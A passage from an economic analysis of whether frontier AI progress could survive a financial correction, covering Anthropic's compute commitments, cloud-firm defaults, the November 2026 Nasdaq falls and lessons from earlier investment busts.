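| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or any block of capacity that it hasn't delivered |
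| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | to May 2029 | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

The SpaceX contract would come to about $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic could end it with 90 days' notice, so it was committed to paying only $3.75 billion at any one time. The risk for Anthropic was that SpaceX could also take the machines back with 90 days' notice.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic could meet its commitments until around the end of 2028 if its revenue stopped growing. In the third quarter, its revenue ran at $68 billion a year and its costs other than compute at $31 billion. If both stayed flat and compute cost $70.7 billion in the first year, it would lose about $34 billion that year. From October 2027, the remaining payments on its commitments to 2030 average $117 billion a year, which would raise the annual loss to $80 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash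 and short-term investments at the end of September to cover these losses. If revenue fell by half, that money would run out in spring 2028.

These dates are probably too early. Anthropic pays some of its costs in shares, has $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, and planned to sell about $90 billion of shares in November through a public offering and a separate placement. If it received all of that, it could last about another year with flat revenue. Even so, it would need revenue of almost $150 billion a year from late 2027 to cover its costs, more than twice the third-quarter rate. Flat revenue may well be worse than the growth scenario Anthropic plans for, which Dario Amodei has said is near the bottom tenth of possibilities.

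A correction that only lowered Anthropic's share price would therefore take years to restrict its compute, but one that made its customers cut their budgets could restrict it much sooner. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic would still be paying the prices it agreed to during a shortage, while rivals rented the same chips for less.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers couldn't rely on being paid the full minimums. US bankruptcy law generally lets a company in reorganisation abandon contracts it hasn't finished carrying out, leaving the supplier with a claim for damages. Amazon's $110 billion contract with Anthropic makes up about 19 per cent of the $578 billion of future business its cloud division has signed. A bankruptcy would therefore also hurt a hyperscaler that had built data centres for a customer who couldn't pay.

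### Chipmakers and the firms that borrow to buy chips

Specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave and Nscale rent out AI chips but have no large search or shopping business to support them financially. Nscale has a $45 billion contract to supply Anthropic with about 460 megawatts of Rubin chips in West Virginia, which Nscale expects to switch on by late 2027, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. A firm with such a contract has to build long before it gets paid. Lenders will advance the money partly because the customer has promised to pay and partly because they can seize the chips if the firm defaults.

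Chipmakers often make such loans safer by guaranteeing that the chips will keep a certain resale value. If the chips sell for less after a default, the chipmaker pays the difference, according to the Federal Reserve's account as described in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). Chipmakers and hyperscalers also buy shares in their customers. Nvidia has stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed in April to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised Amazon over $100 billion of business.

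Circular financing makes it hard to tell how much people really want AI, as the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns. But it can't explain most of the Amazon contract, because even the full $25 billion would cover at most a quarter of what Anthropic has to pay. The rest must come from customers or other investors.

If Nvidia becomes choosier about supporting customers, as it has promised, and guarantees fewer loans, weaker cloud firms will pay more to borrow or fail to get loans. This might not reduce the total amount of compute while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to Microsoft, but in a slump there might be no other buyer. Nvidia's guarantees are also least useful to customers when its own finances are strained, since a fall in chip resale prices would make it pay out on many loans while its sales were falling. Its quarterly revenue is $115.8 billion,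 however, so it could absorb many defaults before reaching that point.

### Governments as a last resort

Governments could buy AI services, invest directly or rescue failing lenders. Sovereign wealth funds are already among the patient investors Slok describes, and Chinese state banks could support developers in China. Scale is a problem in the United States, where replacing even a fifth of this year's spending by the four largest hyperscalers would take about $146 billion annually.

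The timing is also bad. The ECB says many advanced economies have high debts and increased borrowing costs, and it calls fiscal consolidation "overdue". Major central banks have been raising interest rates because of inflation, so they may hesitate to cut them to rescue investors, although a severe crash would probably change their minds.

Governments are more likely to rescue banks than AI laboratories. The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities. Much of that exposure must be to healthy companies, but a government would have strong reasons to prevent a banking crisis. A bank rescue would keep credit available but would not itself pay for chips. It would also require a political decision after the crash had begun, so laboratories can't rely on it as they can on a signed contract.

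### Growing with other people's chips

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share was still less than half when the laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. The rest probably went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and models for fields such as biology and robotics.

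The laboratories have already started taking over compute from other users and from one another. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic could pay up to $15 billion a year. Chip rental prices have risen about 30 per cent this year, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a correction drove start-ups out of the market, the laboratories could rent the chips those start-ups had used for less.

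In the earlier example of a spending freeze, the world's compute stock grows 2.13-fold in the first year and 1.79-fold in the second. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined fifth of that stock and both keep quadrupling their compute every year. They would use 38 per cent of the world's compute after one year and 84 per cent after two, so they could not quadruple again in the third.

Two years is a generous estimate, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it themselves. The laboratories also need money to rent the rest. Anthropic could use its existing cash to take advantage of falling prices for a while. OpenAI would first have to keep raising enough money to cover its losses.

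### When a cloud firm defaults

Suppose a specialised cloud firm borrows $10 billion, adds $2 billion from its shareholders, and buys $12 billion of chips, which it rents to a laboratory. Two years later it still owes $7 billion and can't refinance. The lenders sell the chips for $4 billion in a weak market. The manufacturer had guaranteed a value of $6 billion, so it pays them the remaining $2 billion. The lenders lose $1 billion, and the shareholders lose the $2 billion they invested.

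The chips would probably stay where they are. They need a building, cooling and a power connection, and they lose value every month they sit idle, so lenders would rather sell a running data centre than the hardware alone. A buyer who paid a third of the original price could make money at a much lower rent. The laboratory may lose some weeks of use during a contract dispute. After that it would have the same computing power as before, perhaps for less, unless the new owner finds a customer who will pay more.

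A default during construction would do more harm. The laboratory might owe nothing for capacity that never arrived, as under Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, but it would have no machines when it had planned to start training. The manufacturer could send the undelivered chips to the next buyer, who would still need somewhere to run them. Someone else would have to pay to finish the building, and finishing it would probably take many extra months.

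Several defaults at once could lead to a cut in spending. Lenders would sell many chips at the same time, which would lower the resale price and make the manufacturer pay out on more guarantees. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has warned that the complexity of these arrangements can worsen a sell-off because investors don't know who bears the risk. Those investors might refuse to lend even to sound cloud firms. The surviving laboratories could then buy used chips cheaply, but would find it almost impossible to finance new data centres except through a hyperscaler that could still pay from its own earnings.

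## The share-price falls of November 2026 and the models released around them

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, while several of the companies affected were releasing their best models yet. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index set a record on 6 October, had lost 18 per cent by 20 November, and had regained almost a third of that loss by 4 December. These weeks are the nearest thing so far to a test of whether AI can keep improving through a correction, but the test has barely begun, because companies paid for these models well before the shares fell.

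### The markets from October to December

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Below the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,600 | – | Record close |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% | Falls 5.5% two days after the US elections |
| 13 November | 25,136 | 8.9% | Partial recovery |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18.1% | Falls 5.3% in a day and 10.0% in a week |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 12.6% | Gains 6.7% in a week |
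| 1 December | 24,800 | 10.1% | Recovery continues |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% | Falls 2.4% on news about OpenAI's revenue |

The Nasdaq's record high was about 27,600, an estimate based on the 5 November close, which Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) puts 11.9 per cent below the record. At the 13 November close, given in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), the index was less than 10 per cent below its record. It fell more than 10 per cent below again the following week, which is why 樊 dates the correction to mid-November, while The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) dates it to 5 November.

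On 20 November the broader S&P 500 index entered a correction too. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the biggest companies on the exchange, ended that day 20 per cent below its peak. 樊 reports that Nvidia's shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row and had lost 46 per cent of their value, or about $2.6 trillion.

Many figures in news reports for 5 November disagree because the reporters wrote at different times of day. Nvidia's rival AMD was down 14 per cent in Oreskovic (2026), *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, and 15 per cent in Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), both written before the market closed. AMD ended the day down 17.3 per cent. The Nasdaq 100's loss of value is less certain. The Straits Times gives $2.5 trillion and Stanciuc $2.3 trillion for the same 6.4 per cent fall, so they must have started from totals of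 roughly $39 trillion and $36 trillion.

Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* wrongly says that all three main US indexes rose in the week to 4 December. Only the Nasdaq rose, while the S&P 500 fell about one point and the Dow Jones about 20.

### Elections, interest rates and Nvidia

Share prices fell on 5 November, after elections in which voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres. Chip shares fell 12 per cent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if investors thought the hyperscalers would build fewer data centres. Rising interest rates can't explain the fall, because the yield on ten-year government bonds dropped from 4.90 to 4.84 per cent that day. Investors didn't dislike the election result in general either, since the Dow had risen 3 per cent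 on 4 November.

Such restrictions would slow the growth of compute even if share prices had never moved. The bank UBS estimated that potential construction pauses put at risk around 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. The United States has received 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022. If that share holds, and if none of the capacity at risk opens and the chips cannot be installed elsewhere, the world would lose about 22 per cent of its new compute in 2028. The compute stock would then grow 2.18-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold, about the same slowdown as in the first year of the spending freeze calculated earlier.

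That is close to a worst case, because companies can build elsewhere. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the results that every hyperscaler was now considering whether to build outside the United States. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, expected companies to drop at least 10 per cent of the 800 to 1,000 planned American AI data centres. He also moved his forecast for the peak in capital expenditure growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, Oreskovic reports, but still thought spending would easily exceed $1 trillion that year.

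The causes of the second fall are much harder to separate. In the week to 20 November, the Nasdaq fell 10.0 per cent and the Dow, which contains fewer technology companies, fell 8.0 per cent, so investors were not only selling AI shares. An official at the Federal Reserve said she would consider raising interest rates at several meetings in a row. Bitcoin and emerging-market assets also fell.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned over a personal scandal that raised security concerns. Croucher reports that the company's shares lost 23 per cent that week despite excellent results. Sources disagree about why they fell 14 per cent on the Friday. 樊 attributes the drop to worries about the company's future without Huang, while IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) attributes it to reports that regulators were investigating Nvidia's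 accounts. The board reinstated Huang the following Monday and the shares jumped, but neither his resignation nor his return changed the speed of Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic's flotation is the best evidence from that week on whether investors would still fund frontier AI. It showed that at least one leading laboratory could raise a record sum during a correction. The company sold shares at $83 in the largest flotation ever, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November, when the Nasdaq was already about 13 per cent below its record. The shares fell 8 per cent the next day and briefly dropped below $83 the week after, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), but Anthropic already had the money by then.

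The fall on 4 December was much more specific to AI. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and bond yields went down. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled and was nearly 20 per cent below its quarterly target, after a muted response to its new GPT-6.2 models. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5 per cent, and CoreWeave fell 12.2 per cent. Anthropic rose 4.1 per cent, which fits analyst Luke Lango's view, quoted by Kiplinger, that customers were probably switching suppliers rather than giving up on AI.

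### Two falls that came from AI itself

Share prices can also fall because AI is improving. On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek had released its cheaply trained R1 model, Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, or almost $600 billion. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. But R1 was good news for anyone hoping to get more capability out of a fixed amount of compute. Companies also kept buying chips, and spending on them grew 1.6-fold that year.

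In September 2026, shares reacted to the possibility that AI development would slow. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called for stronger safety measures and even a slowdown in developing models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on Monday morning an index of chip shares fell almost 6 per cent and Amazon fell 1.6 per cent, while Alphabet rose almost 2 per cent, Microsoft 1.6 per cent and Meta 1.4 per cent.

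Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained this split by saying that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centres and rely on the ones they already had, so their spending would fall while their revenue kept rising. Amazon did something similar with warehouses after the pandemic. Oil had also risen above $108 a barrel that morning and the ten-year bond yield had touched 5 per cent, so the talk of a slowdown wasn't the only thing moving prices, but neither would obviously raise Alphabet's share price and lower Nvidia's.

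A hyperscaler's share price is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it will buy. Investors may even reward a company for cutting back, which would give its managers a reason to do so. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that worries about a plan by five technology companies to spend up to $828 billion this year helped to take $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 at the end of October.

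### Credit had tightened before November

Credit became more expensive for the weakest borrowers well before shares fell. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes The Economist on CoreWeave, a specialised cloud firm whose five-year bond yielded 10 per cent in July and 15 per cent by October. The Economist thought worries about debt had spread from the bond market to shares, the reverse of the usual story, in which falling share prices make lenders nervous.

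Credit default swaps give a more direct measure of that worry. They are insurance against a borrower's default, and their price, or spread, is a percentage of the insured debt per year. CoreWeave's spread reached a record 12.68 per cent on 5 November, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $1.27 million a year. A common approximation turns a spread s into a chance of default within five years:

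chance of default = 1 − exp(−5 × s / (1 − R))

Here R is the share of their money that lenders would recover in a default, usually assumed to be 40 per cent. For CoreWeave this gives a chance of default of about 65 per cent, in line with The Economist's figure of over 60 per cent a few weeks earlier. Intel's spread also reached a record 1.5 per cent that day, but that implies only a 12 per cent chance. Sellers of insurance charge extra for taking on risk, so the true chances are probably lower.

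By early December lenders were treating companies with established earnings quite differently from borrowers relying on future revenue, and data centres' debt had been hit hardest, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The ten-year bond yield stood at 5.02 per cent on 4 December, above the level at which Ruchir Sharma expected the government to crowd companies out of the bond market. Traders put the chance of another interest-rate rise the following week at about 95 per cent.

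Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of AI. That may already be true for specialised cloud firms, but it is much less clear for the hyperscalers, whose spending plans all date from before the November falls. Shortly before the falls, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 capital spending range by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Since the falls, Bloomberg has reported a hint of caution at Microsoft, which was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale, three firms that build data centres for others.

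### A bubble index built from The Economist

Economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School have tried to measure whether AI is in a bubble by analysing 170 years of articles from The Economist (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). A language model went through about 796,000 articles, picked out some 468,000 with a substantial discussion of financial markets, and scored each one for signs of speculation. The economists then fed the scores into three statistical models that weight them differently. Overall, the method put the probability of a bubble in September 2026 at 97 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the period before the dot-com crash.

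The economists found that financial journalists warn of bubbles far too often, so the index flags only warnings that are unusually intense for the press. It identified the dot-com boom and the housing boom before 2008. But there were only a handful of large bubbles to learn from in 170 years, and the difference between 94 and 97 per cent is surely too small to mean that the AI bubble is bigger.

The index also measures prices and what people write about them. It doesn't measure when a bubble will burst, how far spending would fall afterwards, or whether the technology works, as the internet did during the bubble of 1999. A reader could accept the 97 per cent figure and still expect AI to improve as quickly as before.

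### The models and proofs of the same weeks

| Date | Release or result | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 on Artificial Analysis's index |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Sol equals GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task |
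| November | AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Settles a question from 1859 |
| 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge show that fluid equations can "blow up" with no outside force | Computer-checkable proof |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes results on lattice cryptography | Machine-checked proofs |
| 1 December | Amazon unveils the open-weight model Ergo, and Nvidia unveils Nemotron 4 | Ergo: about six months behind the best closed models |
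| 2 December | Anthropic settles the invariant subspace problem | Computer-checked counterexample |

Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, first among all models. Anthropic's announcement gives the model's score on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by AI. The comparison of GPT-6.2 Sol with the older GPT-6 Astra also comes from Artificial Analysis, and the estimate for Ergo comes from Raschka. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports the launches of Ergo and Nemotron 4, which came on a day when the shares of both models' developers rose.

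GPT-6.2 Sol is a technical advance that could reduce OpenAI's revenue. If customers moved their work from GPT-6 Astra to Sol, they would have to run almost seven times as many tasks to spend the same amount. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much this switching contributed to the stall in its revenue, but the weak revenue that led investors to sell on 4 December does not necessarily mean that the models were weak.

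The mathematical results were at least as impressive as the product releases. Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released their fluid-flow proof on the day the Nasdaq fell 5.3 per cent. According to Terence Tao's account, the proof removes the outside force that OpenAI's September solution had needed. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Anthropic model found one that doesn't. In early December, djbinder wrote on LessWrong that, by their count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

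None of this shows that AI progress can survive a loss of funding. Fable 5.2 came out four days after the first big fall, and a large training run may take about three months, so Anthropic had probably started training it before the Nasdaq reached its record. The chips it used must have been made even earlier. Even if every investor had withdrawn on 5 November, Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back a finished model.

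The proofs are slightly better evidence, because finding them takes inference, which a laboratory can cut at a day's notice. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on its fluid-flow problem in September, and a company panicking about cash would probably stop such runs early. But the publication dates don't show when the models found the later proofs, and Anthropic, which published two of them, had just raised a record sum.

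### Observations that could show an effect

The first real evidence should come from the spending guidance that the big technology companies usually give with their results around the end of January. Before the fall, four of them looked likely to spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. If they confirm something close to that, the November fall will have affected only share prices. Guidance of about $730 billion, the middle of their range for 2026, would mean a spending freeze, and guidance well below that would mean a cut.

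Chip orders would show whether the money was buying compute. Nvidia's new orders and the length of its order queue would show a change sooner than its sales, because customers order months ahead. Financing terms matter most for companies that can't pay from their earnings, but a sharp rise in the rates lenders charge the hyperscalers would be a much worse sign than another record rate for CoreWeave.

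Models released in late 2027 will be the first that a spending decision made this winter could noticeably affect. If METR's longest time horizon starts at 27 hours and follows the earlier worked example, after a year it would reach about 270 hours with only a fall in share prices, 180 hours with a spending freeze and 80 hours with a spending cut. METR's estimates for long tasks are so uncertain that the difference between 180 and 270 hours could easily be undetectable. A cut should be detectable unless AI-assisted research made up for it.

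If progress slows, sites that already have permission to build offer a way to tell whether the markets or the voters caused it. If permits are the problem, companies will compete for those sites and their price should rise, whereas work will stop there too if the problem is money.

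## Earlier investment busts and research when finance tightens

The market falls of November 2026 are too recent to show how less money affects AI research, but the outcomes of several earlier busts are known. In most of those busts, investment collapsed while the technology kept improving. The main exception is AI itself, which twice lost much of its research funding and took a decade or more to recover each time.

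| Bust | How far investment fell | What happened to performance | How long recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and the internet, from 2000 | About half | Internet traffic kept doubling every year, but the fastest links improved more slowly | About 4 years, to a lower level |
| Chipmaking, from 2000 | Spending on factory equipment fell 59% in two years | New generations of chips arrived with only a short delay | 4 years for chip sales, 17 for equipment spending |
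| Solar power, from 2011 | About 28% in two years | Panel prices fell by more than half | About 4 years |
| AI, from 1973 and again from 1987 | Governments ended or cut many programmes | Progress slowed, and some lines of work stopped | About 10 years the first time, longer the second |
| The US economy, from 1929 | Private investment fell by more than three-quarters | Productivity grew quickly | About 12 years |

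### Telecoms: more traffic, slower research

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that new technology and new regulation set off the American telecoms boom and made demand very hard to forecast. The forecasts were badly wrong. People in the industry often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate but 16-fold at the real one. Companies laid fibre to match the forecasts and borrowed to pay for it.

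The telecoms bust began in 2000. According to Noam (2006), the industry had run up over $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion. Capital investment fell by half, network equipment makers collapsed, and telecoms research "withered". The industry stabilised in 2004, but spending didn't return to the level of the bubble years. The fall in investment was as large as the spending cut in the earlier worked example, so that case is plausible.

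Internet use kept growing. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who tracked internet traffic, estimated that American networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 two years later. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 3 per cent of American adults had broadband at home in 2000 and 42 per cent had it by early 2006.

Traffic could grow because the builders had left so much fibre unused. By estimates from the time, less than 5 per cent of the fibre was carrying traffic. At 5 per cent, traffic could grow 20-fold before it filled the cables, which would take more than four years even if traffic doubled every year. Operators could also increase each fibre's capacity by sending light of many wavelengths down it, which required new equipment at the ends but no digging.

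But traffic measures how much people use a technology. The closest equivalent of frontier AI capability is the speed of the fastest links, which held up less well. Engineers approved Ethernet standards for 100 megabits per second in 1995, 1 gigabit in 1998 and 10 gigabits in 2002. Work on the 10-gigabit standard was well under way before the bust. The next tenfold step, to 100 gigabits, took eight years, until 2010, which was twice as long as the previous step.

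This is only one standard, and faster signals are harder to send down a long fibre regardless of funding. Still, it fits Noam's account of what happened to telecoms research. Croucher and others who cite the telecoms bust as reassurance about AI consider the networks that survived but overlook how quickly better ones arrived.

### Chips and solar panels

Chipmaking is a better test of whether a technology can keep advancing through a bust, because each generation of chips costs more to develop and manufacture than the last. World chip sales fell from $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001 and didn't pass their old peak until 2004. Chipmakers cut their spending on factory equipment from about $48 billion to $20 billion in two years.

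Yet chips kept improving. Intel, then the leading manufacturer, introduced 130-nanometre chips in 2001, 90-nanometre chips in early 2004 and 65-nanometre chips in early 2006. (Smaller numbers mean smaller transistors, so more of them fit on a chip.) The 90-nanometre generation came some months late, but the next one was back on the usual two-year schedule. Intel had cut its capital expenditure from $7.3 billion in 2001 to $3.7 billion in 2003, while raising its R&D budget from $3.8 billion to $4.4 billion.

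Intel could do both because a new generation needs only a few production lines at first. Most of a chipmaker's equipment is for making chips in larger volumes, and the company can postpone adding it when customers stop buying. A frontier AI laboratory could similarly stop adding capacity for customers and keep its training runs growing for a while, since a single training run has used only a small share of the world's AI chips.

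But Intel stayed profitable throughout. Many weaker chipmakers had to pool their research or stop manufacturing the most advanced chips themselves, so fewer companies were left to compete at the frontier.

The solar industry had a more severe shake-out. Solyndra, an American maker of tube-shaped panels, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. The German company Q-Cells followed in 2012, and the main subsidiary of China's Suntech in 2013. World investment in solar power fell from about $158 billion in 2011 to $114 billion in 2013. Annual installations still rose from about 30 gigawatts to 38, so each dollar bought roughly three-quarters more capacity than two years earlier.

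The bust caused part of that gain. Manufacturers had expanded so much that they had to sell panels at or below cost, which ruined their owners but lowered prices for buyers. An AI chip glut could help laboratories with cash in the same way. However, government subsidies in Germany, Japan and China supported demand for solar panels, and nobody guarantees demand for AI to the same extent.

Solar power also lost some variety in panel design. Solyndra's design made sense when silicon was expensive, but it could not compete once ordinary silicon panels became so cheap. That was probably no great loss, but a slump would have ended work on a better design just as easily if it needed several more years of investment.

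### The AI winters

AI researchers call the two long periods of scarce funding in their field AI winters. In Britain the first began with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who judged that AI had fallen far short of its promises and that its methods would fail on problems of realistic size. The government then withdrew support from AI research at all but a few universities. It restored support in 1983 with the Alvey programme, largely because Japan had started an ambitious computing project.

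American speech recognition is a more concrete example of the damage. From 1971 to 1976 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme to build systems that could understand connected speech. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise about 1,000 words, roughly the programme's goal. DARPA declined to fund a follow-up and didn't return to speech on a large scale until the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, IBM continued its own work on statistical methods, which eventually became the dominant approach.

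The second AI winter began around 1987. Companies had bought expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, along with expensive computers designed to run them. The systems were costly to maintain, and cheaper ordinary workstations became just as fast as the specialised computers. The market for those computers collapsed, and DARPA cut its AI programmes sharply.

Research continued anyway. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and in 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM. Work like this needed only a few people and an ordinary computer. Computers also kept getting faster because banks, offices and video-game players paid for them. In Epoch AI's historical data, training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, or grew 1.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips alone could sustain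 about the same pace today. At that rate, compute would take almost four years to grow fivefold, as it has recently done in one.

The AI winters are weak evidence that a fall in share prices would stop AI progress, because their causes were different. Governments cut funding after AI had disappointed them, and part of the slowdown would have happened even with full budgets. A few officials also controlled most of the money. Current models are improving quickly, and many companies in several countries pay for them.

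In one way, though, AI is more exposed to a downturn now than it was during the AI winters. Back then, other customers kept the chip industry in business, so AI researchers could rely on it. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so an AI slump would hurt the industry that makes them.

### Perez's theory of crashes

The economist Carlota Perez has the best-known explanation of why a crash might help a technology. Her *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the spread of each major technology into two periods of two or three decades each. In the first, installation, financiers chase quick gains and pay for far more infrastructure than the market can use, until prices crash. In the second, deployment, established producers take over from the financiers, governments write rules that suit the new technology, and its benefits reach most of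 the economy.

Perez finds this pattern in five revolutions, from the mechanised cotton industry of the 1770s to information technology since 1971. The turning point between the two periods can be short or very long. After the crash of 1929, deployment of the car and mass production wasn't fully under way until after the Second World War.

Critics object that Perez selected only technologies that succeeded. All five transformed the economy, so they must have survived their crashes. Estimating how often technologies recover from a crash requires counting the failures too, such as American plank roads. From the late 1840s, more than a thousand companies built some 10,000 miles of road surfaced with wood. Promoters expected the planks to last 8 to 12 years, but many rotted within 5, and the owners abandoned most of the roads rather than pay for new planks.

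The plank roads failed because they wore out before they had paid for themselves, and the same could happen to AI chips. AI itself is unlikely to disappear as the plank roads did, since hundreds of millions of people already use it.

The theory also covers how widely people use a technology, but it explains little about how fast the best version improves. If Perez is right, AI could spread through the economy for decades after a crash while frontier models improved at half their present pace. An AI crash may not even be one of Perez's turning points, because Perez considers AI a stage in the information revolution, whose great crash came in 2000.

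### The 1930s

The boldest claim for progress without investment comes from the economic historian Alexander Field, who argued in a 2003 paper that American technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period. The main evidence is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In Field's figures, it grew by about 2.3 per cent a year, against 2.0 per cent in the 1920s and 1.9 per cent from 1948 to 1973. Manufacturers also increased the number of scientists and engineers in their laboratories from about 11,000 in 1933 to almost 28,000 in 1940.

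Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later rebuilt the estimates with better data on workers' skills and on more industries. They found slower growth and rejected the claim that the 1930s were the century's best years for productivity. Productivity also rises when companies adopt inventions they already know about, so even Field's original figures don't show that inventors became more productive. It is still surprising that laboratories more than doubled their research staff within seven years of a banking collapse.

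The banking collapse of the Great Depression harmed research. Nanda and Nicholas, in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that companies in counties with more distressed banks produced fewer and worse inventions, particularly if they did R&D in capital-intensive industries. The national damage was limited because enough research-intensive companies were in counties with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. Frontier AI companies do some of the most capital-intensive research, so they resemble the companies that suffered most.

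Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, looked at who stopped inventing. They assigned about 1.4 million patents to counties and separated the counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 (71 per cent of them) from the rest. They then estimated

ln(patents) = county effect + state-and-decade effect + β × (bank suspension × after 1929)

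The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the state-and-decade effect removes anything that affected a whole state in a given decade. β is the remaining extra change in counties with bank trouble. Counties with and without bank trouble had followed similar trends before 1930, which makes it more plausible that the banking crisis caused the difference.

Independent inventors produced about 70 per cent of American patents in the 1920s. Their patents fell 13 per cent more in counties with bank suspensions than in other counties, and the gap persisted for 70 years. Companies with no earlier patents produced 3.4 per cent fewer patents in the counties with suspensions, but large established companies produced 6.4 per cent more. In Cleveland, independent inventors' patents fell by 30 per cent in the 1930s while companies' patents rose by 14 per cent.

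Inventors' access to funding seems to have mattered more than the general state of the local economy. Falling land values, which hurt the wealthy local people who backed inventors, predicted a similar drop in independent patents, while unemployment and falling retail sales did not.

The lost patents were mostly minor ones. Independent patents from the hard-hit counties received about as many later citations in total as those from other counties, because their average quality rose. Chicago's inventors filed 29 per cent fewer patents in the 1930s than in the 1920s, but those patents drew 34 per cent more citations over the following decades.

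Babina and colleagues think this helps reconcile Field's view of the 1930s as a technologically progressive decade with the destruction of the Depression, because large companies hired some of the people who could no longer afford to invent alone. But their method compares counties, so it can't measure how much the Depression reduced invention in the country as a whole.

### Which companies cut their research

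A recession could in theory be a good time for research. When sales are weak, a company loses less by moving people and equipment from production to research. AI companies could do the same with chips their customers no longer wanted.

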